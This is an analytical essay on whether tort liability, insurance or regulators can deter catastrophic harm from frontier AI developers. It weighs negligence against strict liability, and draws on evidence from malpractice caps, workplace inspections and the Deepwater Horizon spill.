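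Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the rules when proof would be too difficult. If a product lacked a warning, for example, they may presume that the buyer would have followed one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that a jury could conclude that a negligent act caused an accident if the act was negligent because it made that type of accident more likely. In an earlier case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. The court awarded full damages even though nobody could show that a search would have saved him.

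Courts are most generous about causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan therefore suggests, though he admits this is speculative, that strict liability could make some cases harder to win, because judges might demand better proof of causation. His answer to Weil helps victims who know which model was involved, but does much less for those who don't know that AI played any part or can't tell which of several models an attacker used.

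Lawsuits are also slow. Several years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment, and most claims settle before a court decides anything other companies could learn from. A developer might release several new models before a court decided whether it had tested the first one properly. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the threat of a long and expensive lawsuit can itself make companies careful. But if a company expects to lose, the delay gives it time to do something reckless.

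### A company with nothing left to lose

A developer that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it. Ramakrishnan adds that liability can make a developer more reckless after an accident. If the developer is likely to go bankrupt anyway, its owners have little left to lose and may want it to take a risk that could save it, which is known as gambling for resurrection.

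Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has caused an accident and will owe $80 billion when the case ends in a few years. In the meantime, it could rush out a new model. The model has a 10% chance of earning $60 billion, a 70% chance of earning nothing, and a 20% chance of causing a second accident with $200 billion of harm.

A developer that owed nothing would refuse this bet. Its expected gain would be 10% of $60 billion, or $6 billion, and its expected loss would be 20% of its $50 billion in assets, or $10 billion. But the developer that owes $80 billion would accept. If the model succeeds, the company will have $110 billion, enough to pay the $80 billion and keep $30 billion, so its owners' expected gain is 10% of $30 billion, or $3 billion. If the model causes a second accident, the owners will have nothing, as they would have without the bet. The expected harm to everyone else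 is 20% of $200 billion, or $40 billion.

Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence may reduce this temptation, because the company still has a chance of winning the first case. The example bears him out, if we assume that the company would certainly have to pay for a second accident:

| Chance of having to pay for the first accident | Owners' expected wealth if the company is cautious | Owners' expected wealth if it rushes out the model |
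|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 billion | $46 billion |
| 50% | $25 billion | $24.5 billion |
| 100% | $0 | $3 billion |

The company would take the bet if it thought it had more than about a 57% chance of having to pay for the first accident. Under a negligence rule, it might also worry that a jury would be less sympathetic if it had behaved recklessly since the accident. A possible government rescue would not remove the temptation, because executives could still lose money, reputation and power if the company became insolvent.

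Ramakrishnan argues from incentives and doesn't give an example of an AI developer behaving this way. He worries that developers are already racing to build AI far more capable than people. A developer deep in debt might see winning that race as its only way to survive.

Fines could create the same problem, since a company that couldn't pay one would also have little to lose. To prevent the second accident, a regulator would need the power to stop the company from launching the model.

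### The most optimistic developer goes first

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value, a problem economists call the winner's curse. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that liability could have a similar effect on AI, because the developers most eager to release their models may be those that most underestimate the danger.

Imagine five developers with similar models and $50 billion in assets each. Each expects to earn $500 million by releasing its model, and each model has a 2% chance of causing an accident that would bankrupt its developer. A developer will release its model if it thinks this chance is below 1%, because a 1% chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million. Four estimate the chance at 1.5% to 3%, so they wait. The fifth estimates it at 0.5% and releases its model. Its true expected loss is $1 billion, so the release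 is a mistake even for the company. Larger damages wouldn't change its decision, since it already stands to lose everything.

The other four may not wait for long. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when one company takes too few precautions, competition can push others to do the same.

Weil proposes compulsory insurance, so that an insurer also has to believe the model is safe. That would help, but the developer could look for the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk, which would bring back some of the winner's curse. Van der Merwe and colleagues also think insurers might find it impossible to cover unprecedented catastrophes of unknown likelihood. They would require every developer of a sufficiently powerful model to take certain precautions, whatever the developer believed about the risk. The regulator choosing those precautions could also underestimate the danger, but safety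 would then depend on one official estimate rather than the lowest of five estimates by companies with a commercial interest in the answer.

### Why he prefers negligence to strict liability

Ramakrishnan expects liability to keep an important role even after governments regulate AI. He would base it on negligence, partly because developers collect only some of the benefits of their models. Suppose a model's ability to answer questions about drug doses is worth $100 million to society, of which the developer earns $20 million, and people misuse the answers to cause $40 million of harm. Society gains $60 million on balance. But under strict liability the developer would pay $40 million to earn $20 million, so it would make the model refuse such questions. Under negligence, the developer could let the model keep answering them as long as a court would consider that reasonable.

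Ramakrishnan thinks this has probably happened with vaccines. Some makers left the market or cut production because of their liability, even though society gained far more from the vaccines than the makers did. One legal study he cites found that vaccine research flourished after Congress shielded the makers from liability.

Weil answers in his 2024 reply to Ramakrishnan and his co-authors that governments should subsidize the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan objects that a general subsidy would not change what the model does. If the developer received $50 million whatever it did, it would take the money and still have its model refuse questions about drug doses. The subsidy would have to be at least $20 million and depend on the model answering those questions. Officials would need to know how much each ability is worth and when the model should use it. This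 is awkward for Weil, who prefers liability largely because he thinks officials know too little to write good safety rules.

Weil's argument that strict liability encourages new safety methods is stronger. Negligence liability can push companies to do more than official rules require, for instance when most of the industry already takes a precaution, but it gives them less reason than strict liability does to be the first to take one.

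The objection about lost benefits is also weaker against strict liability that covers only catastrophes, since this would hardly affect advice about medicines. Ramakrishnan replies that it is hard to say which abilities are dangerous enough to qualify. A model that can attack a power grid by itself probably qualifies, but the answer is less clear for one that finds flaws in complicated software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their systems, so releasing the model might prevent more attacks than it enables.

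He also doubts that judges would accept strict liability under existing law. Judges have generally not applied it to companies that sell dangerous items, such as guns, and the leading modern summary of American tort law excludes activities in common use. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous AI to spread quickly, so this exclusion could come to cover it. But Weil argues that training frontier models is clearly uncommon for now, because it takes so much computing power.

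Ramakrishnan's other main reason concerns companies that can't pay for the harm. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $1 trillion of damage with the first and $5 trillion with the second, but the second is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the second. Under negligence, it might avoid liability by choosing the safer release. The company's lawyers could also tell executives that better precautions might save the company from bankruptcy.

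A second example of his shows how limited this advantage can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe with $200 billion of harm, and it can choose among three levels of safety spending. The expected costs follow from his figures:

| Safety spending | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total expected cost under strict liability | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
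| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company would spend $10 million. Under negligence, it would spend $50 million if a court treated that program as reasonable care, because it would then owe nothing for any harm. But if the court required the $200 million program, which is best for society, the company would again spend only $10 million and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the more expensive programs. On his own numbers, that incentive can't be enough for the $200 million program, because the company would expect to lose only $100 million even if it took no precautions. He accepts elsewhere that bankruptcy remains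 a severe problem under negligence.

### Can negligence cover dangers that nobody knows how to prevent?

Weil's main objection to negligence is that a developer might escape liability when no known precaution would have made its model safe. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they took reasonable precautions.

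Ramakrishnan is probably right that a jury would dislike the excuse. But the rule for drugs applies to a drug that nobody should use, whereas a frontier model may help millions of people while carrying a small risk of disaster. A court would find it much harder to call the release of such a model negligent, especially if the developer's rivals had released similar ones.

Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, or that clearly violated what people expect of a safe system, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A stronger version would require the developer to prove it had been careful. Victims would then depend less on expert witnesses, who may be hard to find because so many have ties to the developers.

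Unlike product liability, negligence applies even before a company has sold anything. A developer that guarded a model carelessly could be liable if the model escaped from its computers or an employee stole it.

### Extra damages and personal liability

A legislature could try to correct some of liability's bad incentives by increasing liability. Ramakrishnan suggests that a developer that loses a lawsuit could owe more than compensation if it had failed to investigate and disclose the harm, or if it had not employed competent, independent people to look for risks of that kind.

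Extra damages can give a developer a financial reason to disclose harm it has caused, but only if it could afford to pay them. Suppose a developer has secretly caused $100 million of harm, and victims would trace the harm to the company one time in five. As with Shavell's firm that dumps waste at night, total damages would have to be five times the harm, or $500 million, for the developer to expect to pay as much by staying silent as by disclosing. A developer with $50 billion could pay that. If the harm were $20 billion, however, the damages would have to be $100 billion, which it couldn't pay.

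Ramakrishnan also considers making officers and directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not employed independent examiners. They could face the same liability if the company had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer used and that could plausibly have prevented the disaster.

No director could pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe either, but a director could lose a house and savings, and hiring outside examiners is a cheap way to avoid that. This makes personal liability more promising than extra damages, which may matter little to executives whose company is already bankrupt. Personal liability would still have little effect on directors who were sure no catastrophe would happen. After a first catastrophe, directors facing personal ruin might also want to gamble on a risky new model. And if the developer chose and paid the examiners, the examiners might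 be lenient to keep the work.

Ramakrishnan thinks these proposals deserve study but doubts that any of them would be enough, because liability by its nature discourages companies from learning about dangers and encourages failing companies to gamble. He says little about why each remedy would fall short. One clear problem is that a jury would not decide whether the examiners had been good enough until after the catastrophe.

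### Who would check the developers

Ramakrishnan wants the law to require frontier developers to investigate and reduce the dangers of their work. Independent examiners, either government officials or private firms, would have the legal power to check that developers were doing this well, before anyone was harmed. He doesn't propose a particular agency or say whether developers should need a license. In an earlier essay with Dean Ball, he described options ranging from compulsory disclosure to close supervision like that of nuclear power.

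This approach deals with several of the problems he describes. A developer could no longer choose not to look for dangers, and an overconfident one would have to meet the same requirements as its rivals. If the examiners or a regulator could also block a release, they could stop a failing company from gambling with a new model. But a company that might have to cancel a release after a bad test would have a reason to choose easy tests. The examiners would therefore have to design some of the tests themselves, which takes expertise.

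Ramakrishnan's own account of expert witnesses shows how hard it would be to find such examiners. Former employees of the developers founded and largely staff many of the organizations that test models independently, and he thinks many of these people probably still have shares and friends at their old companies. Several employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, used to work at companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The testing organizations also depend on developers for access to the models, so they have a reason not to offend the developers. A public agency would have to recruit from much the same group of people.

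With a legal right to examine the models, examiners wouldn't depend on developers' goodwill and could compare the methods of several companies. The government could forbid examiners to own shares in the companies they inspected, but it couldn't do much about their friendships with people there or their hopes of a future job there.

Examiners would need to know whether the developer had searched properly for dangers and acted on what it found. That is easier than writing detailed safety rules, which requires knowing how to make a model safe, but it can still be harder than a jury's task. Jurors don't need much expertise to see that something has gone wrong when a chatbot encourages a teenager to commit suicide. Examiners would have to recognize a danger that had not yet hurt anyone, and developers might know more about it than the examiners did.

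Ramakrishnan would keep liability as a backstop to regulation, partly because regulators might lack competence or come under the industry's influence. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. They would generally let a developer use its compliance with the rules as evidence of reasonable care, but compliance wouldn't guarantee that it won the lawsuit. They warn that if compliance gave complete protection from lawsuits, developers would have less reason to do more than the rules required, and safety practices could stop improving while people still knew little about the dangers.

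## Hospitals and workplaces: measured effects of lawsuits, insurance and inspections

Weil and Ramakrishnan argue mostly from incentives, because AI developers have faced few damages awards and few inspectors. Economists have much better data on American hospitals and workplaces. Some states have cut what injured patients can collect in court, most employers pay for insurance against injuries to their workers, and safety agencies have picked some of the workplaces they inspect at random. Researchers can therefore check whether people got hurt less often when hospitals and employers faced more pressure from lawsuits, insurance costs or inspections.

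### Patient safety after states capped damages

A patient harmed by careless treatment can sue for medical malpractice, a kind of negligence claim. Many states cap damages for pain, suffering and other losses that have no market price. If fear of lawsuits makes doctors more careful, a cap should lead to more injuries.

Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that certain non-fatal hospital injuries increased after states capped malpractice damages. In an earlier draft, which Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell in 2015, they compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 states that did not. After the caps, a broad range of preventable hospital injuries gradually became 10% to 15% more common, but deaths did not noticeably rise.

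Zabinski and Black counted injuries from hospital billing records, which miss many of them. A bigger weakness is that all five states acted within a few years of each other, so some other change in health care or regulation could have caused the increase. They concede this, although their results were similar across the five states and across types of injury.

Frakes and Jena (2014) found much smaller effects in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, which used a national sample of hospital records from 1979 to 2005. After a cap on damages, hospital deaths from conditions such as heart attacks and strokes rose by an estimated 0.8%, while preventable complications of childbirth fell by 1.2%. Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 95% confidence intervals ruled out increases of more than about 7%. Cancer screening also barely changed.

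The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Frakes and Jena studied deaths, avoidable hospital admissions and childbirth, while Zabinski and Black found most of their increase in other non-fatal injuries. Frakes and Jena's hospital records also end in 2005, just as the last of the five states adopted its cap, so they could not have detected a gradual decline there.

A cap also removes only part of the threat of a lawsuit. California allowed $250,000 for pain and suffering and Wisconsin allowed $750,000, and patients could still collect their medical bills and lost wages. Frakes and Jena also estimated what would happen if caps eliminated malpractice verdicts, but the confidence intervals for those estimates were wide enough to include a 17% rise in hospital deaths and a 33% rise in injuries to mothers. Their evidence that caps do little harm is therefore much stronger than any evidence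 that doctors would be just as careful without liability.

### Why the threat may be too weak to measure

Engstrom points out that only around 2% of negligently injured patients sue and one in six valid claims receives nothing. At those rates, a careless injury leads to a payment about one time in 60. Nearly all doctors have insurance, and their premiums seldom depend on their own record. Carelessness therefore costs a doctor very little, whether or not damages are capped.

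Most other studies have also found little effect. Mello, Frakes, Blumenkranz and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with the threat of liability and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable admissions found a link. Results were more mixed for measures such as patient injuries and satisfaction, where five of 12 studies found a significant link in some analyses.

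*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (Sage and Underhill, 2020), an editorial published with the review, explains why such studies could miss a real effect. Researchers in 21 of the 37 studies measured the threat of liability by the number or cost of claims, or by the price of insurance. But bad care also leads to more claims, which can hide any improvement in care that the threat of lawsuits produces. Doctors also tend to know little about their state's law, so they may not notice when it changes.

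Sage and Underhill expect liability to work better on hospitals than on individual doctors, since most serious errors have organizational causes and hospitals can change how they work. An AI developer is more like a hospital than an individual doctor because it has lawyers who follow changes in the law and managers who can act on their advice.

*How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a newer review covering more than 100 results, concludes that caps generally don't make patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from caps, helped fund it. The review includes two studies by Frakes and Jonathan Gruber of military bases, where active-duty patients cannot sue their doctors. Frakes and Gruber found that doctors ordered fewer tests for these patients, but found no effect on birth outcomes. The ban on suing is a harder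 test than a cap because it removes liability completely. But military doctors still answer to their superiors, so the studies don't show what would happen with neither lawsuits nor supervision.

Courtemanche and Garuccio found more encouraging results for limits on joint and several liability. Under this rule, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of several defendants, such as a hospital with more money than the doctor. In studies of states that limited it, six results showed better outcomes for mothers or babies, three showed no effect, and none showed harm. One possible reason is that doctors became more careful once a richer defendant could no longer end up paying their share.

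The effect of liability on drivers has been just as hard to measure. Engstrom describes nearly a dozen studies of no-fault laws, which reduce what careless drivers have to pay. Some researchers found more road deaths after New Zealand and Quebec adopted such laws, while others found no effect in American states. The risk of dying in a crash may deter careless driving more than the risk of a lawsuit does.

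### What happened when courts expected better care

Courts in malpractice cases mostly judge doctors by what other doctors customarily do, so the profession largely sets its own legal standard. Frakes and Jena argue that caps on damages, which weaken the penalty, matter so little because this standard required little more than doctors were already doing.

They tested this idea using a change in the standard itself. Courts once compared doctors with others in the same locality, but from the 1960s most states switched to a national standard. About 14 did so during the period Frakes and Jena studied. Where care had been worse than average, the switch meant that the law demanded more. The table compares its effect in those states with the effect of a cap:

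| Harm to patients | Estimated change after a cap | Largest increase within the 95% confidence interval | Estimated change after a higher standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | +6.6% | −7.6% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | +4.9% | −47.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | +5.7% | −12.6% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | +6.9% | −40.3% |

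The improvements look large, but their exact size is uncertain. When Frakes and Jena adjusted for other differences among the states, the estimated fall in avoidable admissions shrank from 47% to 22%, while the estimated fall in injuries to mothers grew from 13% to 29%. States with unusually poor care might have moved towards the average even without the change in law, but Frakes and Jena checked for this and found that the improvement began only when the law changed. In states that already had better care, where the national standard was arguably less demanding, they found no clear decline. In their 2016 paper, they claimed only that care "may improve" under a higher standard.

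This result suggests that if courts judge negligence only by whether an AI developer did what its rivals did, lawsuits may add little to the precautions the industry already takes. A higher standard might change more, but someone would have to set it. Frakes and Jena suspect that doctors responded mainly to being told what good care was, and less to the fear of being sued. If so, a regulator that published the same standard might have achieved much of the same improvement.

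### Insurance that charges employers for injuries

Employers are more responsive than doctors when injuries reliably cost them money. Most American employers must carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work whether or not the employer was careless. In return, workers usually give up the right to sue. The system works much like strict liability with compulsory insurance, so it is closer to Weil's proposal than malpractice law is.

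Insurers set many employers' premiums partly by their past claims, which is called experience rating. An employer with more injuries pays more, and higher benefits make each injury more expensive. But higher benefits also reduce what workers lose when they get hurt, so workers may take less care or file more claims. *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries* presents a model in which raising benefits increases injuries less at firms with stronger experience rating. These tend to be large firms, because insurers rely more on a large firm's own record.

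Moore and Viscusi (1989) estimated that death rates at work would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation, so employers' extra caution outweighed any carelessness among workers. They combined a 1982 survey of American households with new federal data on deaths at work, and looked at how death rates varied with benefits.

That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is weaker than a randomized trial would provide. Places with generous benefits may have safer workplaces for other reasons, and a survey from one year can't show whether deaths fell after benefits rose. Moore and Viscusi also had to extrapolate from differences in benefits to a country with no workers' compensation. The true effect could be much larger or smaller than 20%.

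Even so, the contrast with malpractice makes sense, because an injured worker knows who the employer is, doesn't have to prove negligence, and can usually get compensation without a trial. Employers, who can prevent injuries, therefore pay for far more of the harm than doctors and hospitals do under malpractice law.

### Inspections chosen by lottery

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces federal workplace safety rules. The economists Kniesner and Leeth doubted that it had done much to reduce accidents. They cited estimates that employers paid workers an extra $210 billion a year for accepting dangerous jobs, compared with $132 million in OSHA fines. On those figures, a company that made its workplace safer would save far more in wages than in fines. But workers can only demand extra pay for dangers they know about, and inspectors can do more than issue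 fines.

Inspections are hard to evaluate because agencies often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and these would usually have fewer injuries the next year even without an inspection. California's safety agency, however, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones between 1996 and 2006. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 51%).

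In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) called the study a randomized controlled trial and said the improvement seemed to last at least five years. But the researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn firms to inspect, so they built a comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and size. The Department of Labor therefore rated the causal evidence as moderate. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes the result more believable.

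The researchers found no sign that inspections hurt employment, sales or credit ratings, but the sales estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with a fall of about 8%.

These firms were already paying for injuries through workers' compensation. Levine estimated that an inspection saved an employer and its insurer between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years, including indirect costs such as lost production. The estimate relies on executives' guesses about indirect costs and leaves out what firms spent fixing the problems. But if it is even roughly right, paying for injuries had not been enough to make many firms find all the precautions that would have saved them money.

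This is evidence against the idea that companies can be left to find the best precautions if they have to pay for the harm. It is weaker evidence against Weil's claim about frontier developers, because the firms in the study had an average of 34 employees, and insurers don't adjust a small firm's premium much for its own injuries. The inspectors also knew a lot about common hazards from decades of accidents, while AI inspectors would have far fewer accidents to learn from and would visit companies that employ many of the world's leading experts.

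In a larger federal study, the same three researchers examined 13,251 high-injury workplaces from 2001 to 2010. OSHA had randomly chosen which of them to inspect. Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work over that year and the next three. Since OSHA visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, the estimated effect of an actual inspection was a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result this large about 7% of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

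Within the next three years, inspectors also visited 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, so the comparison probably understates the benefit. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. Even if each one prevented only 0.8 serious injuries, the agency would spend about $4,250 per injury prevented.

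Older studies, including one by Viscusi in 1979, found no link between inspections and injuries, but Levine notes that most later studies did find one. The later studies make it hard to argue that safety inspectors accomplish nothing, but they don't show that inspections do more than financial pressure. Moore and Viscusi estimated the effect of a whole insurance system on deaths, while Levine and his colleagues measured the additional effect of one inspection on injuries at firms that already had the insurance.

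OSHA also oversees about 8 million workplaces, of which it and its state partners have the resources to visit less than 1%, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Johnson and colleagues found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well. A regulator of frontier AI could inspect every company it oversees, because there would be only a handful, but it would have difficulty knowing what to look for.

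### Do lawsuits make products safer?

The workplace studies do not show how much lawsuits improve safety when companies already face other pressures. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argued that for many widely sold products, lawsuits may add too little safety to justify their high cost. A company whose product hurts people can already lose customers, and regulators often set safety standards. Studies of private aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine had not shown that lawsuits made them safer.

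The tort scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that a few studies of a few products couldn't support such a broad conclusion, and that consumers and regulators often learn of a danger too late. Lawsuits can fill some of those gaps. They also thought Polinsky and Shavell had left out much of what tort law is for. They argued that someone injured by a defective product has a right to hold its maker to account, whether or not the lawsuit makes later products safer.

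Goldberg and Zipursky are right that failing to find an effect in a few industries doesn't show that there is none. But their point about rights doesn't help decide which system would prevent more harm. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning gives a useful test for that question, because it implies that lawsuits are most valuable where customers and regulators put little pressure on a company.

An AI catastrophe would probably meet both conditions. Most of the victims might never have used the model, so they couldn't have protected themselves by choosing a safer one. Ramakrishnan also points out that American developers face little pressure from regulators. Polinsky and Shavell's doubts about product liability therefore give little reason to reject liability for AI catastrophes, though they do suggest that lawsuits would add less if a strong regulator already existed.

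### From frequent injuries to a rare disaster

Researchers could measure the effects of caps and inspections because thousands of people get hurt in hospitals and workplaces every year. Even so, a lottery for inspections among 13,251 unusually dangerous workplaces did not settle whether inspections worked. Nobody could run a comparable test for AI catastrophes.

Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and a new law or liability rule would cut this to 0.5%. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 37% without the change and 61% with it. A decade without a catastrophe after the change would therefore be only weak evidence that it had worked, because that outcome would have been fairly likely anyway.

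Workers' compensation also depends on injuries happening regularly. An insurer can charge a dangerous factory more because the factory has a record of claims. Every AI developer would have a clean record until the first catastrophe, so an insurer would have to judge the danger in some other way. A worker's injury is also easy to trace to an employer and small enough for an insurer to pay for, and neither may be true of an AI catastrophe. Studies of oil companies' bonds and bankruptcies are more relevant to a firm that can't pay for the damage it causes.

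Policies that prevent small harms may not prevent large ones either. Zabinski and Black found more injuries after damage caps but no visible increase in deaths, so the precautions that doctors dropped may have done little to prevent deaths. In California, inspections seemed to reduce the cost of injuries more than their number, which might mean that they prevented the more serious ones, but the confidence intervals are too wide to be sure. Even serious workplace injuries are far more familiar than an AI catastrophe, and inspectors know many of the causes of those injuries.

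Choosing inspection targets by past injuries can also send inspectors to the wrong places. According to an article published by the Center for Progressive Reform, OSHA targeted workplaces by injury rate and so inspected many firms that were following the rules, while it missed others where dangerous conditions had not yet caused grave harm. The researchers suspected that financial turmoil and violations of other regulations would be better warning signs. A regulator could look for both at an AI developer before anyone was hurt, and Ramakrishnan fears that financial trouble might tempt a developer to gamble on a risky model.

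## Oil drilling: a weak regulator and firms that could not pay

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had just finished drilling it. Eleven workers died, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. BP, which operated the well, was rich enough to pay for enormous damage and knew it could be liable. A federal agency had approved BP's plans and had the power to inspect the rig. Neither BP's liability nor the agency's supervision prevented the accident.

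Most American oil producers are far smaller than BP, and many could not pay even for a modest cleanup. A 2001 change in Texas law let an economist measure how such firms respond when they must guarantee cleanup money in advance.

### The agency that policed drilling and collected the revenue

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, enforced the safety rules for offshore drilling, but it also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's income from the leases. Graham and Reilly (2011) reported the findings of the presidential commission they had chaired in *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*. The commission found that politicians wanted the lease revenue and companies wanted quick permits, and that together they often pushed MMS to put both ahead of safety.

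MMS also failed to keep up with the industry. The number of producing wells in Gulf waters deeper than 1,000 feet rose from 65 in 1985 to 602 in 2009. Yet Weaver (2014), in the Houston Journal of International Law, reports that the agency's budget began a steep decline in the 1990s, just as deepwater drilling began to grow quickly. She calls the training of inspectors "abysmal" and says the staff who reviewed drilling applications were not competent to assess the technology that safety depended on. When the agency tried to reform its rules, the industry or skeptical political appointees delayed and blocked the changes.

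Oil companies paid higher salaries, so MMS had trouble hiring good engineers. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) reports that one federal employee thought the industry had 10 times the agency's expertise in containing a deepwater leak. When officials asked two inspectors what they would do if the government took over containing the leak from BP, both said they would hire a major oil company.

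This supports Weil's view that a regulator will know less than the companies it oversees. But the government had capable people elsewhere, whom it brought together only after the blowout. Graham and Reilly say that once scientists from the Energy Department, the national laboratories and the US Geological Survey joined the effort to stop the leak, officials could supervise BP properly and make it justify its decisions.

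MMS relied heavily on the industry's own technical standards. The American Petroleum Institute, which wrote some of them, also lobbied for the industry and had long opposed tougher safety rules. At a 2010 U.S. House hearing, one speaker complained that MMS had left oil executives "on the honor system" by letting them decide how to comply with a safety requirement.

Federal regulations set no procedure or passing standard for the negative pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil and gas can push past the cement seal. At Macondo, the test showed that the seal had failed, but the people running it concluded that the well had passed.

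The injury records gave little warning either. Graham and Reilly compared five countries and found that American offshore workers had the highest reported death rate but the lowest reported injury rate. They suspected that American companies were failing to report many injuries. An inspector or insurer who judged American rigs by their injury records would have thought they were unusually safe.

### Why the $75 million cap did not protect BP

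The Oil Pollution Act limited a company's liability for damages from an offshore spill to $75 million. Soon after the Deepwater Horizon spill, BP set aside $20 billion for the people and businesses harmed. Years later it put the total cost at about $65 billion, including cleanup costs and government penalties, which the cap did not cover.

The cap does not apply to a company that was grossly negligent, broke a federal safety regulation, failed to report the spill or refused to cooperate in the cleanup. BP waived the cap in 2010, and in 2014 a federal judge found that it had been grossly negligent.

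Because of these exceptions, a weak regulator can also make lawsuits less of a threat. If a company breaks a safety rule and causes a spill, it can owe the full damages. But if the regulator has never written a rule on the subject, the victims may have to prove gross negligence to recover more than the cap. At Macondo, there was no federal rule on how to judge the pressure test.

Graham and Reilly thought the law did too little to make companies careful. The cap was low, and an offshore operator had to prove only that it could pay between $35 million and $150 million. Even $150 million is less than a quarter of 1% of what the spill cost BP. If a poorer company had caused the spill, it might have gone bankrupt long before paying all its victims. A national fund, financed by a tax of 8 cents on each barrel of oil, could have contributed at most $1 billion.

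They wanted Congress to raise both the liability cap and the amount a company had to prove it could pay. Raising only the cap would do little to deter a company that had no more money to lose. But they worried that large increases would drive competent smaller companies out of offshore drilling.

### Why the prospect of a huge bill was not enough

Suppose a safety check costs $1 million in rig time and a blowout would cost the company $65 billion. The check is worth paying for if it reduces the chance of a blowout by more than 1 in 65,000, so the company should be willing to pay for almost any useful precaution. Yet Graham and Reilly found that many decisions by BP and two of its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, increased the risk while saving time and money, whether or not the companies intended that trade-off.

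One explanation is that BP's managers misjudged the risk. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling blamed a "culture of complacency" that grew while deepwater drilling was very profitable and free of major crises. If the managers had thought a blowout had a one-in-a-million chance of happening, preventing it would have seemed worth only $65,000, so the $1 million check would have looked like a waste.

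Managers may also care more about this year's costs than about a disaster that will probably never happen while they are in charge. If a manager skips the check on 20 wells, and each skipped check adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a blowout, the manager saves $20 million and has a 99.8% chance of causing no blowout. The company's expected loss rises by $130 million, but that increase won't appear in the accounts unless a well blows out.

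Several companies also shared the work. BP operated the well, Halliburton supplied the cement and Transocean owned the rig. Graham and Reilly found poor communication within and between them. A contractor has less reason to look for mistakes if it expects someone else to catch them or pay for them. The federal rules focused on the operator, so Graham and Reilly wanted rig owners to have their own legal duty to assess and manage the risks. A similar problem could arise in AI if one company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and each relies on the other to test for dangers.

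A single disaster can't show that liability had no effect. Oil companies had drilled many deepwater wells without a disaster, and nobody knows how many more blowouts there would have been if they had not been liable for the damage. But the accident does show that a company can have tens of billions of dollars at stake and still fail to take cheap precautions.

BP's liability also gave it a reason to conceal the size of the spill. Its penalty under the Clean Water Act depended on how much oil escaped, and BP controlled access to the damaged well. Grist (2010) quotes the presidential commission's warning that BP had "real incentives" to keep control of the estimates. BP later pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over its statements about the flow. The early estimates were too low, which seems to have hampered attempts to plug the well, according to Graham and Reilly.

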